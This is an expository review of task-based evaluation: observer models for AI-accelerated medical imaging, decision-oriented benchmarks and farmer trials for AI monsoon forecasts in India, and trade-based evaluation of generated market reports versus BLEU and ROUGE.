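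LROC assumes at most one lesion per image, whereas the free-response ROC (FROC) curve allows any number of lesions and marks. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of low-dose CT scans of the colon, describes the curve as plotting the share of lesions located against the average number of false marks per case. If 100 scans contain 50 lesions, and a reader marks 40 of them along with 120 harmless spots, the reader is at 0.8 on the vertical axis and 1.2 on the horizontal. The horizontal axis has no upper limit, so the area under the curve has no natural maximum. The alternative FROC curve solves this by using only the most confident false mark in each case, so that its horizontal axis is a false-positive rate between 0 and 1.

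### Four kinds of observer

The 2021 disagreement between the formula and the readers shows that "task-based" does not settle the acceleration question until someone has chosen the observer.

| Observer | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Whether the data contain enough information for the task | Whether any real reader can use it |
| Linear | How much of that information a weighted sum of pixel values can use | What a non-linear reader, or one who has to search, would do |
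| Human-like | How people would probably do across many settings | Whether the match holds away from the settings used for calibration |
| Human | How these readers do on these cases | Whether better readers or software could do more with the same images |

Researchers can make a linear observer more human-like by giving it channels that resemble human vision and adding internal noise, which represents the random variation in a person's judgement. O'Neill, Valdez and colleagues (2022) did this for fourfold-accelerated brain scans in *Modeling human observer detection in undersampled magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reconstruction*. If **K** is the covariance of the channel outputs, they gave the internal noise a covariance of ε × diag(**K**), so each channel's noise variance is proportional to the variance of its output. Without internal noise, the observer outperformed the four human readers.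 They raised ε until the observer matched the readers' average on one set of images, then used that value to predict the results for the others.

The sets differed in regularization, a penalty that suppresses aliasing by favouring smoother or simpler images. The human-like observer predicted human performance well at mild and moderate penalties but overestimated it at heavy ones. Human performance stayed about level over a wide range of penalties and then fell. RMSE followed much the same pattern, so using it to choose the penalty would have led to a similar choice here. The reconstruction in this study used fixed mathematical penalties instead of a trained network.

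For search tasks, Lin and Gifford replaced the channelized observer with a two-stage one that picks out suspicious places and then examines each one, as people seem to do. They compared it with four volunteers on simulated images from a pinhole camera. One version without a threshold on image features matched the volunteers well for the three smallest pinholes, but not across the full range of pinhole sizes.

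### Neural networks as ideal observers

The ideal observer ranks cases by the likelihood ratio

Λ(**g**) = p(**g** | signal present) / p(**g** | signal absent)

where **g** is the data. For realistic anatomy, nobody can write these two probabilities down. A neural network can get round this by learning to classify examples. If half the examples contain a signal, the probability of a signal given the data is Λ/(1 + Λ), which always rises with Λ. A network that estimates this probability correctly therefore ranks cases in the same order as the ideal observer and has the same ROC curve. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, pushes it towards that estimate. It is the average of −log(the probability that the network gave to the correct answer).

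Li, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Application of learned ideal observers for estimating task-based performance bounds*, started with one network layer and added more until another layer reduced the cross-entropy by less than 1%. The network's AUC was statistically equivalent to the ideal AUC on two simple tasks where they could calculate the ideal exactly. Harder tasks don't allow this check, and a network with too little capacity or training would make the performance limit look lower than it is.

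They then simulated breast CT scans made from different numbers of X-ray views and compared standard reconstructions before and after a U-Net cleaned them. These are the results for detecting a known lesion at a known location.

| | Standard, 256 views | U-Net, 256 views | Standard, 32 views | U-Net, 32 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (decibels) | 46.9 | 65.8 | 41.9 | 62.2 |
| SSIM | 0.788 | 0.9997 | 0.686 | 0.9988 |
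| Learned observer's AUC | 0.965 | 0.958 | 0.870 | 0.845 |

The U-Net images from 32 views score far better than the standard images from 256 views on PSNR and SSIM, but far worse on AUC. The loss in AUC was larger when the observer had to distinguish a spiky mass from a smooth one. With 32 views, the AUC for that task was 0.849 on the standard images and 0.792 on the U-Net images.

The U-Net took the standard image as its input, so by the data-processing inequality its output could not improve an ideal observer's performance. The experiment estimated the size of the loss. In one case, with 256 views and a lesion at a random place, the U-Net images had a slightly higher AUC (0.695 against 0.693). This can't be a true gain for an ideal observer, so it gives an idea of the error in the estimates. The results don't establish that a radiologist would do worse with the U-Net images, since people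 may find the streaky standard images harder to read.

For MRI, the learned observer can work on the k-space data before image reconstruction. In *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods*, Li, Kc and colleagues (2025) simulated a brain scanner with eight receiver coils, both without acceleration and at 4-, 8- and 12-fold acceleration. The best achievable performance at detecting a small signal fell as acceleration rose. At 12-fold acceleration, a U-Net reduced the RMSE from 0.155 to 0.032 and raised the SSIM from 0.55 to 0.95 without improving detection. In their example images, the signal disappeared at 4-fold acceleration and above.

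Such a limit can show that an acceleration is too high, but not that it is acceptable. If a diagnosis requires an AUC of 0.90 and the limit at eightfold acceleration is 0.85, no future network can make an eightfold scan sufficient. If the limit is 0.95, the scan contains enough information, but someone still has to test whether a radiologist can use it in the reconstructed image.

### An observer calibrated on human readers

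An observer that imitates people would be more useful for that second step. In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built one at the FDA by training a neural network on a resolution test. Each synthetic brain image contained either a short line or a pair of dots, and the observer had to decide which. Poor resolution makes the two look alike. The study simulated an eight-coil scanner at full sampling and at 4.9- and 16.4-fold acceleration.

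A network trained on every example could learn to recognise signals too faint for people. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues had a trained reader take a forced-choice test of 50 pairs for each combination of brightness, length and acceleration. They trained the network only on combinations where the reader got all 50 right. The correct answers used in training still came from the simulation.

Yu and colleagues then compared the network with four readers, who each judged 160 different pairs under four conditions. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat the network as similar to people if the proportion correct differed by less than 0.1, and the difference was below that in all four conditions.

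| Images | Human readers | Calibrated network |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9-fold, conventional | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 4.9-fold, U-Net | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 16.4-fold, conventional | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 16.4-fold, U-Net | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The U-Net raised PSNR by 5.6 decibels at 4.9-fold acceleration and by 6.9 at 16.4-fold. At 4.9-fold, it also made the shortest signals (4 and 5 mm) easier to tell apart, as measured by the calibrated network. But compared with a full scan, the AUC was about 25% lower for 4 mm signals and 5% lower for 5 mm ones. At 16.4-fold, the losses were about 40% and 10%, even though the signals were nearly twice as bright. In one 16.4-fold example, the U-Net turned a line into what looked like two dots, yet the image had a better PSNR and SSIM than the conventional one.

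Yu and colleagues conclude that at 16.4-fold the U-Net was no better than the conventional method for most signal lengths, but the results from their human readers suggest otherwise. People improved from 0.89 with the conventional method to 0.96 with the U-Net, while the calibrated network improved only from 0.95 to 0.96. For signals of 5 and 6 mm, people improved from 0.83 to 0.93 and the network from 0.91 to 0.94. The permitted margin of 0.1 was wider than the difference between the two methods, so the network could pass the test and still fail to show most of the benefit to people. Anyone using a stand-in for human decision-makers, including a language model, needs to check that it reproduces the differences in human performance between outputs as well as the overall level.

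### Radiologists reading accelerated scans

Studies with radiologists and real patients are closer to the clinical decision, but they can compare only a few settings. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, eight experienced radiologists read prostate scans at full sampling and at three- and sixfold acceleration. With one standard type of image, the AUC was 0.86, 0.82 and 0.80. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the confidence interval for the loss at sixfold extends to 0.12, so a substantial loss is still possible. The radiologists also agreed less with each other at sixfold. When they had the full set of images, the AUC hardly changed, at 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85.

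*Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols* reports a smaller drop in detection for a target that is easier to see. Four radiologists examined 88 patients' scans for injuries including tears of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder joint. Their sensitivity for these tears was 98–100% at twofold acceleration and 95–98% at fourfold. Fourfold acceleration may therefore be acceptable for detecting rotator cuff tears but too much for detecting tiny brain lesions.

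In other studies, radiologists give their opinion of the images instead of a diagnosis. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists rated the image quality of a commercial system on a five-point scale, without knowing which scans were accelerated. These ratings measure approval by expert users, but Herman and colleagues' readers could no longer detect the dot at an acceleration where the images still looked acceptable.

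### Observer-usable information

All these comparisons rely on AUC or a close relative, which has two limitations. It is made for two classes, and it flattens out near 1, where good systems become hard to tell apart. Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, propose a measure from machine learning called V-information. It is the amount by which an image reduces uncertainty about the right answer for a particular family of observers, V:

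V-information = H(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Y is the right answer, X is the image, and H(Y) is the uncertainty before anyone sees the image, which is 1 bit if there are two equally likely answers. H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward, measured as the lowest average cross-entropy that any observer in the family V can reach. If V contains every possible observer, V-information equals mutual information. If V is limited, processing the image can increase V-information, though it can never increase mutual information.

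Suppose an observer who sees an image is 90% sure of the answer and is right 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so V-information is 0.53 bits, and the AUC is 0.90. At 99%, V-information is 0.92 bits and the AUC is 0.99. At 99.9%, they are 0.99 bits and 0.999. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.07 bits of V-information but only 0.009 to the AUC.

Lu and colleagues tested the measure on simulated scans from a low-field scanner, which uses a weaker magnet and produces noisier, blurrier images. Restoring the images with a U-Net raised the PSNR from 15.7 to 30.0 decibels. They then trained networks of increasing depth, as observers, to detect a small signal. In one setting, restoration improved the performance of the shallower networks but reduced that of the deeper ones, by both V-information and AUC.

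The same formula works with more classes. The observer gives a probability to each possible answer, and the cross-entropy uses the probability of the correct one. Lu and colleagues' observers decided whether a scan contained zero, one or two signals. With equal numbers of each, the initial uncertainty was log₂3, or 1.58 bits. Between two stages of training one observer, accuracy rose only from 0.96 to 0.97, while V-information rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

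Some of this extra sensitivity may be an artefact, because Lu and colleagues computed V-information on the training images and AUC and accuracy on separate test images, and deeper networks tend to fit their training images more closely. V-information also doesn't depend on what anyone does with the answer. If a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 10%, an image that lowers a healthy patient's estimate from 12% to 4% avoids a biopsy. An image that lowers it from 4% to 1% also adds information, but it changes nothing for the patient.

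## AI monsoon forecasts and farmers' planting decisions

A farmer deciding when to sow acts on a threshold, as a doctor does when ordering a biopsy. Much of India's farming depends on a single rainy season of about four months. Seed sown after an early shower may sprout and die if a dry spell follows, but a farmer who waits too long loses part of the growing season. Farmers therefore need to know the local onset of the monsoon, the date when continuous rain begins in their area.

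AI weather models learn from decades of past weather. They now often outperform traditional models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere, while using a small fraction of the computation. Developers usually train them to minimise the average error of a global forecast a few hours ahead, then run them repeatedly to forecast further ahead. Traditional evaluations focus on large-scale quantities, such as the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. A good score on these doesn't show that the model can help a farmer choose a sowing date.

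### A benchmark built around the sowing date

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, started from the farmer's decision and worked back to the metrics. They adapted an existing agronomic definition, in which monsoon onset is the first day of a five-day wet spell with at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. The dry-spell condition excludes false starts, but checking it for an onset five days away requires a rainfall forecast for about 35 days. They replaced it with a calendar rule and counted the first such wet spell after June 2, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala, at India's southern tip. This removed about 74% of the false onsets, but the benchmark misses any true onset before June.

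The baseline is climatology, which here means the average onset date since 1901 in each area of roughly 400 by 400 km. Farmers often know this date from experience, so a forecast is worth sending only if it is more accurate.

The evaluation covers forecasts started twice a week from early May. Many earlier studies started their forecasts shortly before an onset that they knew had happened, which leaves little chance for a false alarm. Masiwal and colleagues used three main metrics:

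- The mean absolute error is the average number of days between the predicted and actual onset.
- The miss rate is the share of actual onsets in the forecast period for which the model predicted no onset.
- The false-alarm rate is the false-positive rate, as on an ROC curve.

For forecasts of 1 to 15 days, a predicted onset counts as correct if it is within three days of the actual onset. A prediction of onset tomorrow is a false alarm if the rains are two weeks away, even though onset does occur within the 15 days. The error in days does not distinguish early predictions from late ones, but a farmer who sows two weeks early may lose the crop.

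### Six AI models and one physics-based model

Masiwal and colleagues compared six AI models with the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In the core monsoon zone, which covers much of central India, most models predicted onset dates 1 to 15 days ahead with errors about two days smaller than climatology's. They also missed fewer onsets and had a similar rate of false alarms. At 16 to 30 days ahead, most matched climatology or did worse. No model was best across all metrics and regions. The main test period, 2019 to 2024, had only six monsoons, so the researchers also tested the openly available AI models on 1965 to 1978, before most of their training data begin.

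A second version of the test defined monsoon onset by continental-scale winds instead of local rain. The models' errors were now three to four days smaller than climatology's, and most models still had an advantage at 16 to 30 days. Someone looking only at the winds would conclude that the models were useful a month ahead, about twice as far as the rainfall results support. Part of the difference may come from the data, since most models were trained on the same weather record that supplied the "true" winds, while the rainfall data came from independent gauges.

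Masiwal and colleagues chose models for actual use partly by elimination. They excluded one model because they couldn't run it in real time, one because it lacked skill several weeks ahead, one because in some years it never predicted an onset, and one because it took about a hundred times as much computing as the others. That left ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines a physical simulation with neural networks. India's agriculture ministry texted forecasts built from these two models to about 38 million farmers in 2025.

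The 2025 season was a good test because it was unusual. The monsoon reached the mainland eight days early, on May 24, then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. These are the models' results for the core monsoon zone before any statistical correction.

| | Climatology | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, 1–15 days ahead | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False-alarm rate, 1–15 days | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
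| Miss rate, 1–15 days | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| Error, 16–30 days ahead | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False-alarm rate, 16–30 days | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| Miss rate, 16–30 days | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

Both models did far better than climatology in the first two weeks. After that, AIFS was worse on all three metrics, while NeuralGCM had smaller errors and fewer misses but slightly more false alarms. The table covers one season in ten neighbouring areas, so a single large weather pattern could account for much of the difference.

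### Calibration and discrimination

Some of the models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or random inputs. If 30 of 50 forecasts predict onset in a given five-day period, the forecast probability is 0.6. These probabilities are calibrated if onset happens in 60% of the cases given a probability of 0.6. The AUC measures a separate quality, discrimination, which is high when cases with an onset get higher probabilities than cases without one.

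The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. It depends on both properties, as one can see by grouping the forecasts by their stated probability:

Brier score = average of (fₖ − oₖ)² − average of (oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here fₖ is the probability stated in group k, oₖ is how often the event happened in that group, and ō is how often it happened overall. The first term is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, is larger when the event's frequency differs more between groups. The third is the same for every forecaster. The Brier skill score is the percentage by which a forecast improves on climatology's Brier score.

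Masiwal and colleagues found that, over 1 to 30 days, the IFS had a better Brier skill score than NeuralGCM but a lower AUC than both NeuralGCM and climatology. The lower AUC means the IFS was worse at ranking likely and unlikely onset periods. Better calibration can produce this pattern because it improves the Brier score without changing the AUC.

Ensemble size may also be part of the explanation. The IFS had 11 runs and NeuralGCM had 51. Masiwal and colleagues adjusted the Brier score for ensemble size, but the AUC has no standard adjustment. With 11 runs, a probability can take only 12 values, so ties are common. The AUC formula in their paper gives no credit for a tie, while the usual formula gives half. The result shows that the two measures can disagree, but it is weak evidence that the IFS discriminates worse.

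An invented example separates the two properties completely. Suppose a forecaster issues 200 forecasts of the probability of a damaging dry spell after the first rains. Half of the forecasts are 60%, but a dry spell follows only 40% of them. The other half are 20%, and a dry spell follows 10% of them. A statistician then corrects the forecasts by changing every 60% to 40% and every 20% to 10%.

| | Original forecasts | Corrected forecasts |
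|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.1 |
| Calibration error | 0.025 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Brier score | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Brier skill score | −1% | 12% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The correction turns a forecast slightly worse than climatology into one that is clearly better. The AUC stays at 0.70 because the correction keeps the cases in the same order, as does any correction that applies the same increasing function to every probability. A correction that differs between one-week and four-week forecasts, for example, can change the order of the cases when an evaluator pools the two sets of forecasts.

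### The cost-loss rule

Whether the miscalibration does any harm depends on who uses the forecast. The simplest model of a user is the cost-loss model, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy analysed in *The Value of Climatological, Categorical and Probabilistic Forecasts in the Cost-Loss Ratio Situation* (1977). A user can pay a cost C for protection against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. Going without it has an expected cost of p × L, where p is the probability of the event. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when pL > C, or

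p > C/L

Suppose that delaying sowing costs a farmer 50 units of income and that a dry spell after sowing would cost 100. The farmer should delay if the chance of a dry spell is above 0.5. If the forecast chance is 0.6 but the true chance is 0.4, the farmer delays and loses 50 units, when sowing would have had an expected cost of only 40. Over 100 such forecasts, the farmer loses 1,000 units on average by trusting them.

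The same error is harmless to some neighbouring farmers. A farmer whose C/L is 0.3 should delay sowing whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.4, and one whose C/L is 0.7 should sow in either case. Miscalibration changes a decision only when the user's C/L lies between the stated probability and the true one.

Differences between farmers are also the reason to send probabilities instead of instructions. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) point out that a forecaster doesn't know who has irrigation, savings or a relative with a job in town. If the true chance of a dry spell is 0.4, the message "no dry spell expected" suits the farmer with a ratio of 0.5 and misleads the one with a ratio of 0.3. They prove that calibrated probabilities serve every farmer at least as well, on average, as a yes-or-no message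 derived from them. The proof assumes farmers understand the probabilities, so the team used focus groups to help design the messages.

The cost-loss model includes only two actions, protecting or not protecting, and protection always works. A farmer can also change crops, buy hardier seed or plant only some of the land. The model also treats a unit of money as equally valuable in good years and bad ones, unless C and L are defined as losses of well-being.

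### The dispute over AUC

Critics object that a measure of usefulness shouldn't ignore an error that costs users money. The AUC also takes no account of C/L, so a rise of 0.02 has no fixed meaning for anyone's decisions. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed an alternative for medicine in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n cases, and t is the probability above which the user acts. The weight on false positives follows from the cost-loss rule. Acting before a real event saves L − C and acting needlessly wastes C, so the ratio of waste to saving is C/(L − C), which equals t/(1 − t) when t = C/L. A user who never acts has a net benefit of zero.

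For the 200 dry-spell forecasts, the net benefit is as follows.

| User's C/L | Original forecasts | Corrected forecasts | Always delay sowing | Never delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.118 | 0.147 | 0.118 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.071 | 0.071 | −0.071 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.100 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |

At a ratio of 0.5, the original forecasts are worse than no forecast, and the corrected ones are only as good as no forecast. At 0.15, the original forecasts are no better than always delaying. The AUC is 0.70 in every row. Vickers and Elkin plot net benefit against the threshold, so that users with different costs can each read the net benefit at their own threshold.

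*What Is a Good Forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes the quality of forecasts, which is how well they correspond to what happens, from their value, which is the benefit someone gets from using them. In the middle row, the correction improved the forecasts' quality, raising the Brier skill score from −1% to 12%, but didn't change their value to a farmer with a ratio of 0.3. The Brier score is therefore a proxy metric too, though it at least penalises bad calibration.

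The statistician David Hand made a more technical objection in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009). If each user picks the best threshold for their costs, the AUC amounts to an average of their losses over a range of possible costs, but the weights in that average depend on the model being tested, so two models are compared by different standards. Peter Flach and colleagues replied in 2011 that the problem disappears if one doesn't assume optimal thresholds, and that the AUC is then a consistent average of performance over the thresholds set by a model's own scores. This resolves the mathematical problem, but a farmer uses only one threshold, and the AUC doesn't measure performance at that threshold alone.

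A more practical defence is that calibration is usually easier to repair than poor discrimination. A statistician with enough past forecasts can find out that a forecast of 0.6 really means 0.4 and relabel it, as in the example, but relabelling can't separate wet weeks from dry ones if the model gave them the same score. A developer choosing which model to improve may reasonably look at the AUC first, particularly when future users and their costs are unknown. The work by Aitken and colleagues partly supports this. A standard correction fixed much of the overconfidence in NeuralGCM's raw probabilities, but at longer lead times the corrected model still did worse on some metrics than a simple statistical model. It needed more information, which the researchers had to add from another source.

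The defence applies more to developers than to recipients, because a farmer who gets a forecast by text message has no archive of past forecasts to correct it with.

The AUC also depends heavily on the mix of cases. In the 2025 evaluation by Masiwal and colleagues, climatology had an AUC of 0.94 at 1 to 15 days, although its dates were wrong by six days on average. The AUC was probably this high partly because many of the comparisons were trivially easy: the evaluation began on May 2, when the definition ruled out any onset for another month. Aitken and colleagues scored only forecasts that the programme actually sent before the local onset, starting in late May. Their final system's AUC on those forecasts was 20 percentage points higher than climatology's.

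Ben Van Calster, Gary Collins and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 performance measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions*. They recommend reporting the AUC together with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition. For monsoon forecasts, the equivalent would be a curve of net benefit over the range of C/L that farmers face. Masiwal and colleagues report calibration and several accuracy metrics, but they do not estimate that range.

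### What farmers already know

The average onset date is too easy a baseline. By late June, a farmer whose fields are still dry knows that the rains haven't come and expects them soon, whereas a fixed climatology still assigns most of the probability to dates that have passed. Aitken and colleagues built a baseline that updates:

P(onset next week, given none so far) = P(onset next week) / P(no onset so far)

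In one area in south-central India, climatology gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after June 26. If the rains haven't started by June 26, that chance rises to 42%. It rises because the monsoon starts after June 26 in only about 21% of years there, a share implied by the two figures (9% ÷ 42%).

This simple calculation beat the raw NeuralGCM forecasts. Aitken and colleagues conclude that, beyond one week ahead, the AI models alone did not improve enough on what farmers already knew to justify sending their forecasts. For a farmer who has been watching the weather, the models therefore add less than their two-day advantage over fixed climatology suggests.

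The system used in 2025 combined the updated baseline with rainfall forecasts from AIFS and NeuralGCM. A regression set each source's weight according to how far ahead the forecast was, and gave less weight to a predicted wet spell at times of year when false starts are common. In tests on 2000 to 2024, with each year held out in turn, the system's one-week forecasts had Brier scores about 25% better than fixed climatology and 15% better than the updated baseline. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted out to four weeks.

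Good scores didn't mean that every forecast arrived in time. In seven areas, the rains met the agronomic definition of onset before any forecast went out. In five more, a forecast went out one to three days late. Aitken and colleagues excluded these forecasts from the scores because the model wasn't at fault, but late forecasts couldn't help farmers decide whether to wait for the onset.

### What farmers did

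The benchmark has a task, a population of places and years, and several figures of merit, but no observer. Masiwal and colleagues chose metrics that matter for planting but did not measure planting itself, so the benchmark does not show whether forecasts change what farmers do.

Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether forecasts change farmers' decisions, not only whether they raise yields or profits. A one-season study captures only one outcome of the weather, however many farmers it includes. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood and none comes, the precautions look like a waste. A good forecast can also lower a farmer's average income. In their example, the chance of drought is normally 10%, and a farmer without a forecast does best to skip insurance, for an average income of 90. A farmer whose forecast identifies the years when the risk is 50% buys insurance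 in those years. Average income falls to 89.7, but well-being, which they model as the square root of income, rises from 9.0 to 9.3 because the farmer avoids the worst outcomes.

But a changed decision is good evidence only if the forecast is calibrated and accounts for what farmers already know. Aitken and colleagues assume both conditions in their proofs. The miscalibrated forecast of 0.6 also changes a decision, but it leaves the farmer worse off.

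The best evidence that farmers respond comes from a randomised trial of a different forecast, reported in *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024). The trial assigned 250 villages in the state of Telangana to a monsoon forecast, an insurance offer or neither. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research issued the forecast about 40 days ahead, as a range of dates without probabilities. According to a summary by the research network J-PAL, *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*, farmers who learned the monsoon would come later than they expected cut their cultivated land by 22%. Those who learned it would come earlier increased theirs by 21%, and those who already expected the right date changed nothing. An average over all the farmers would hide most of this response, because the increases and decreases largely cancel out.

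The effects on income are less certain. Floods disrupted the season, and although estimated profit fell by $341 for farmers who got bad news and rose by $493 for those who got good news, both estimates are imprecise. Food consumption per person rose by 7%.

Farmers in other countries have responded to forecasts too. *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a review by the Innovation Commission, reports that farmers in Pakistan were less likely to irrigate or spray pesticide when a forecast predicted heavy rain. In Colombia, farmers who received weather forecasts and price information by text message spent less on labour, though the price information may account for some of the reduction.

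The main published figure for the 2025 programme comes from telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, by the news agency IANS, reports a minister's statement that 31–52% of farmers adjusted their planting decisions, mostly how they prepared the land and when they sowed. The surveys relied on what farmers told government call centres and had no comparison group. Some farmers would have changed their plans anyway in a year when the monsoon stalled for weeks.

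A randomised study in the state of Odisha compared two ways of delivering forecasts to farmers, and every group received them. PxD, a non-profit that helped run the programme, describes the design in *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. Farmers in 57 randomly chosen blocks (administrative areas) received the forecasts by both voice call and text, and farmers in the remaining blocks received only texts. The researchers surveyed 2,058 farmers about what they remembered, understood and planted. An update to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025) added a second round of questions on yields and spending. The comparison can show whether a voice call adds anything to a text, but if both groups respond equally to the texts, it will find no effect even if the forecasts changed what everyone planted.

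## Written briefings for traders and intensive-care staff

India's agriculture ministry sent its monsoon forecasts as text messages, and text guides many other decisions. An investor may buy a stock after reading a market report, and a nurse may adjust a baby's oxygen after reading a summary of its vital signs. Researchers who study text generation call it intrinsic evaluation when they score the text itself, and extrinsic evaluation when they measure how well people do something with it. Extrinsic evaluation is another name for task-based assessment. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, consider it the most meaningful kind. They give the example of a project that sent smokers computer-written letters and counted how many quit. Extrinsic evaluation is less common than intrinsic evaluation because of its cost, as in imaging.

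### What BLEU and ROUGE count

The usual automatic scores compare a text with a human-written reference by counting matching n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words.

BLEU measures precision, the share of the text's n-grams that also appear in the reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, introduced it in 2002 for machine translation. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference, so "the the the the the the the" scores 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat". The full score combines the precisions p₁ to p₄ for sequences of one to four words:

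BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

BP penalizes a text for being shorter than the reference. If the text has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is larger than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, mainly measures recall, the share of the reference summary's n-grams that appear in the summary being scored. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-4 counts four-word sequences. ROUGE-SU counts single words and pairs of words that occur in the same order, even with other words between them.

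Neither score accounts for which words matter. Suppose the reference is "Sales rose in every region last quarter, profits reached a record high, and the bank has recalled its loan."

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Sales rose in every region last quarter, profits reached a record high. | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| The lender wants its money back, despite strong sales and record profits. | 0.32 | 0 |

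The higher-scoring summary omits the recalled loan, the one fact that might make a shareholder sell. RMSE has the same weakness when it gives a better score to a scan that is missing a lesion.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets and warn that scores for single sentences often differ from human judgement. Averaging over many sentences evens out differences in wording, but it doesn't help if a system regularly leaves out the same kind of fact. To validate BLEU, they asked two groups of ten people to rate translations from 1 to 5, with one group judging only readability and fluency. BLEU ranked five translators, three of them machines, in the same order as the raters did. The test therefore linked BLEU to raters' approval but didn't measure what readers did with the translations.

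### Market reports and six investors

In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) scored market reports by the trades readers made. They collected transcripts from professional financial news channels over 30 days. Morning briefs summarised the previous session and overnight news, and closing reports interpreted the day's trading and previewed the next session.

GPT-4o then wrote its own versions in two ways. For the first, a program chose the stocks with the largest price swings, trading volumes and net purchases by institutions, and GPT-4o wrote about those. For the second, GPT-4o wrote from news about the companies that the journalists had mentioned, so experts had chosen the stocks.

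Three AI models and three people with two to seven years' investing experience read the reports. After each one, they could pick any number of Taiwanese stocks to buy or sell. A purchase was correct if the stock rose by more than 0.55%, and a sale if it fell by more than 0.50%. The price had to move that much by that day's close for morning briefs and by the next day's opening for closing reports. The table gives the percentage of correct trades.

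| Investor | Morning: journalists | Morning: GPT-4o, program's stocks | Morning: GPT-4o, experts' stocks | Closing: journalists | Closing: GPT-4o, program's stocks | Closing: GPT-4o, experts' stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.9 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 55.6 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.9 | 47.0 | 42.4 | 61.6 | 54.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.4 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.5 | 56.9 | 55.2 |
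| Person A | 39.6 | 43.1 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| Person B | 36.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 50.8 | 49.4 | 53.5 |
| Person C | 34.4 | 49.3 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 75.0 | 54.2 |

All three models did best with the journalists' closing reports, but all three people did better with GPT-4o's closing reports on the experts' stocks than with the journalists'. Huang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge generated reports by their practical value instead of their similarity to expert texts. They did not calculate overlap scores, but any score that used the journalists' text as the reference would have ranked that text first.

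The sample is too small to support much more than that. People made about 3.7 trades per closing report, or roughly 110 each over 30 reports of one type. The difference between two accuracies based on that many trades has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. The three people gained 9, 3 and 12 points from GPT-4o's reports on the experts' stocks, and none of these gains is twice the standard error. Their average gain of 8 points would be borderline significant if the trades were independent, but stocks tend to rise and fall together, and all three people traded on the same days. The paper doesn't give the number of trades for each person, so Person C's 75% could come from as few as four trades.

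Some of the paper's generalisations also go beyond the results in its table. The paper says accuracy was consistently better when experts selected the stocks, but accuracy was higher with the experts' stocks than with the program's in only 7 of the 12 comparisons.

The accuracies are hard to compare because the models could choose which trades to make. An investor who trades only when very confident will usually be right on a larger share of trades than one who also acts on weaker hints. The models made about 17 trades per morning brief with the journalists' text and 5 with GPT-4o's text on the program's stocks. At their average accuracies, that is about 7 correct and 10 wrong trades, against 2.3 correct and 2.8 wrong. The GPT-4o brief led to a higher percentage of correct trades, but the journalists' brief led to about three times as many. Which is worth more depends on the size of the gains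 and losses, which the paper does not report.

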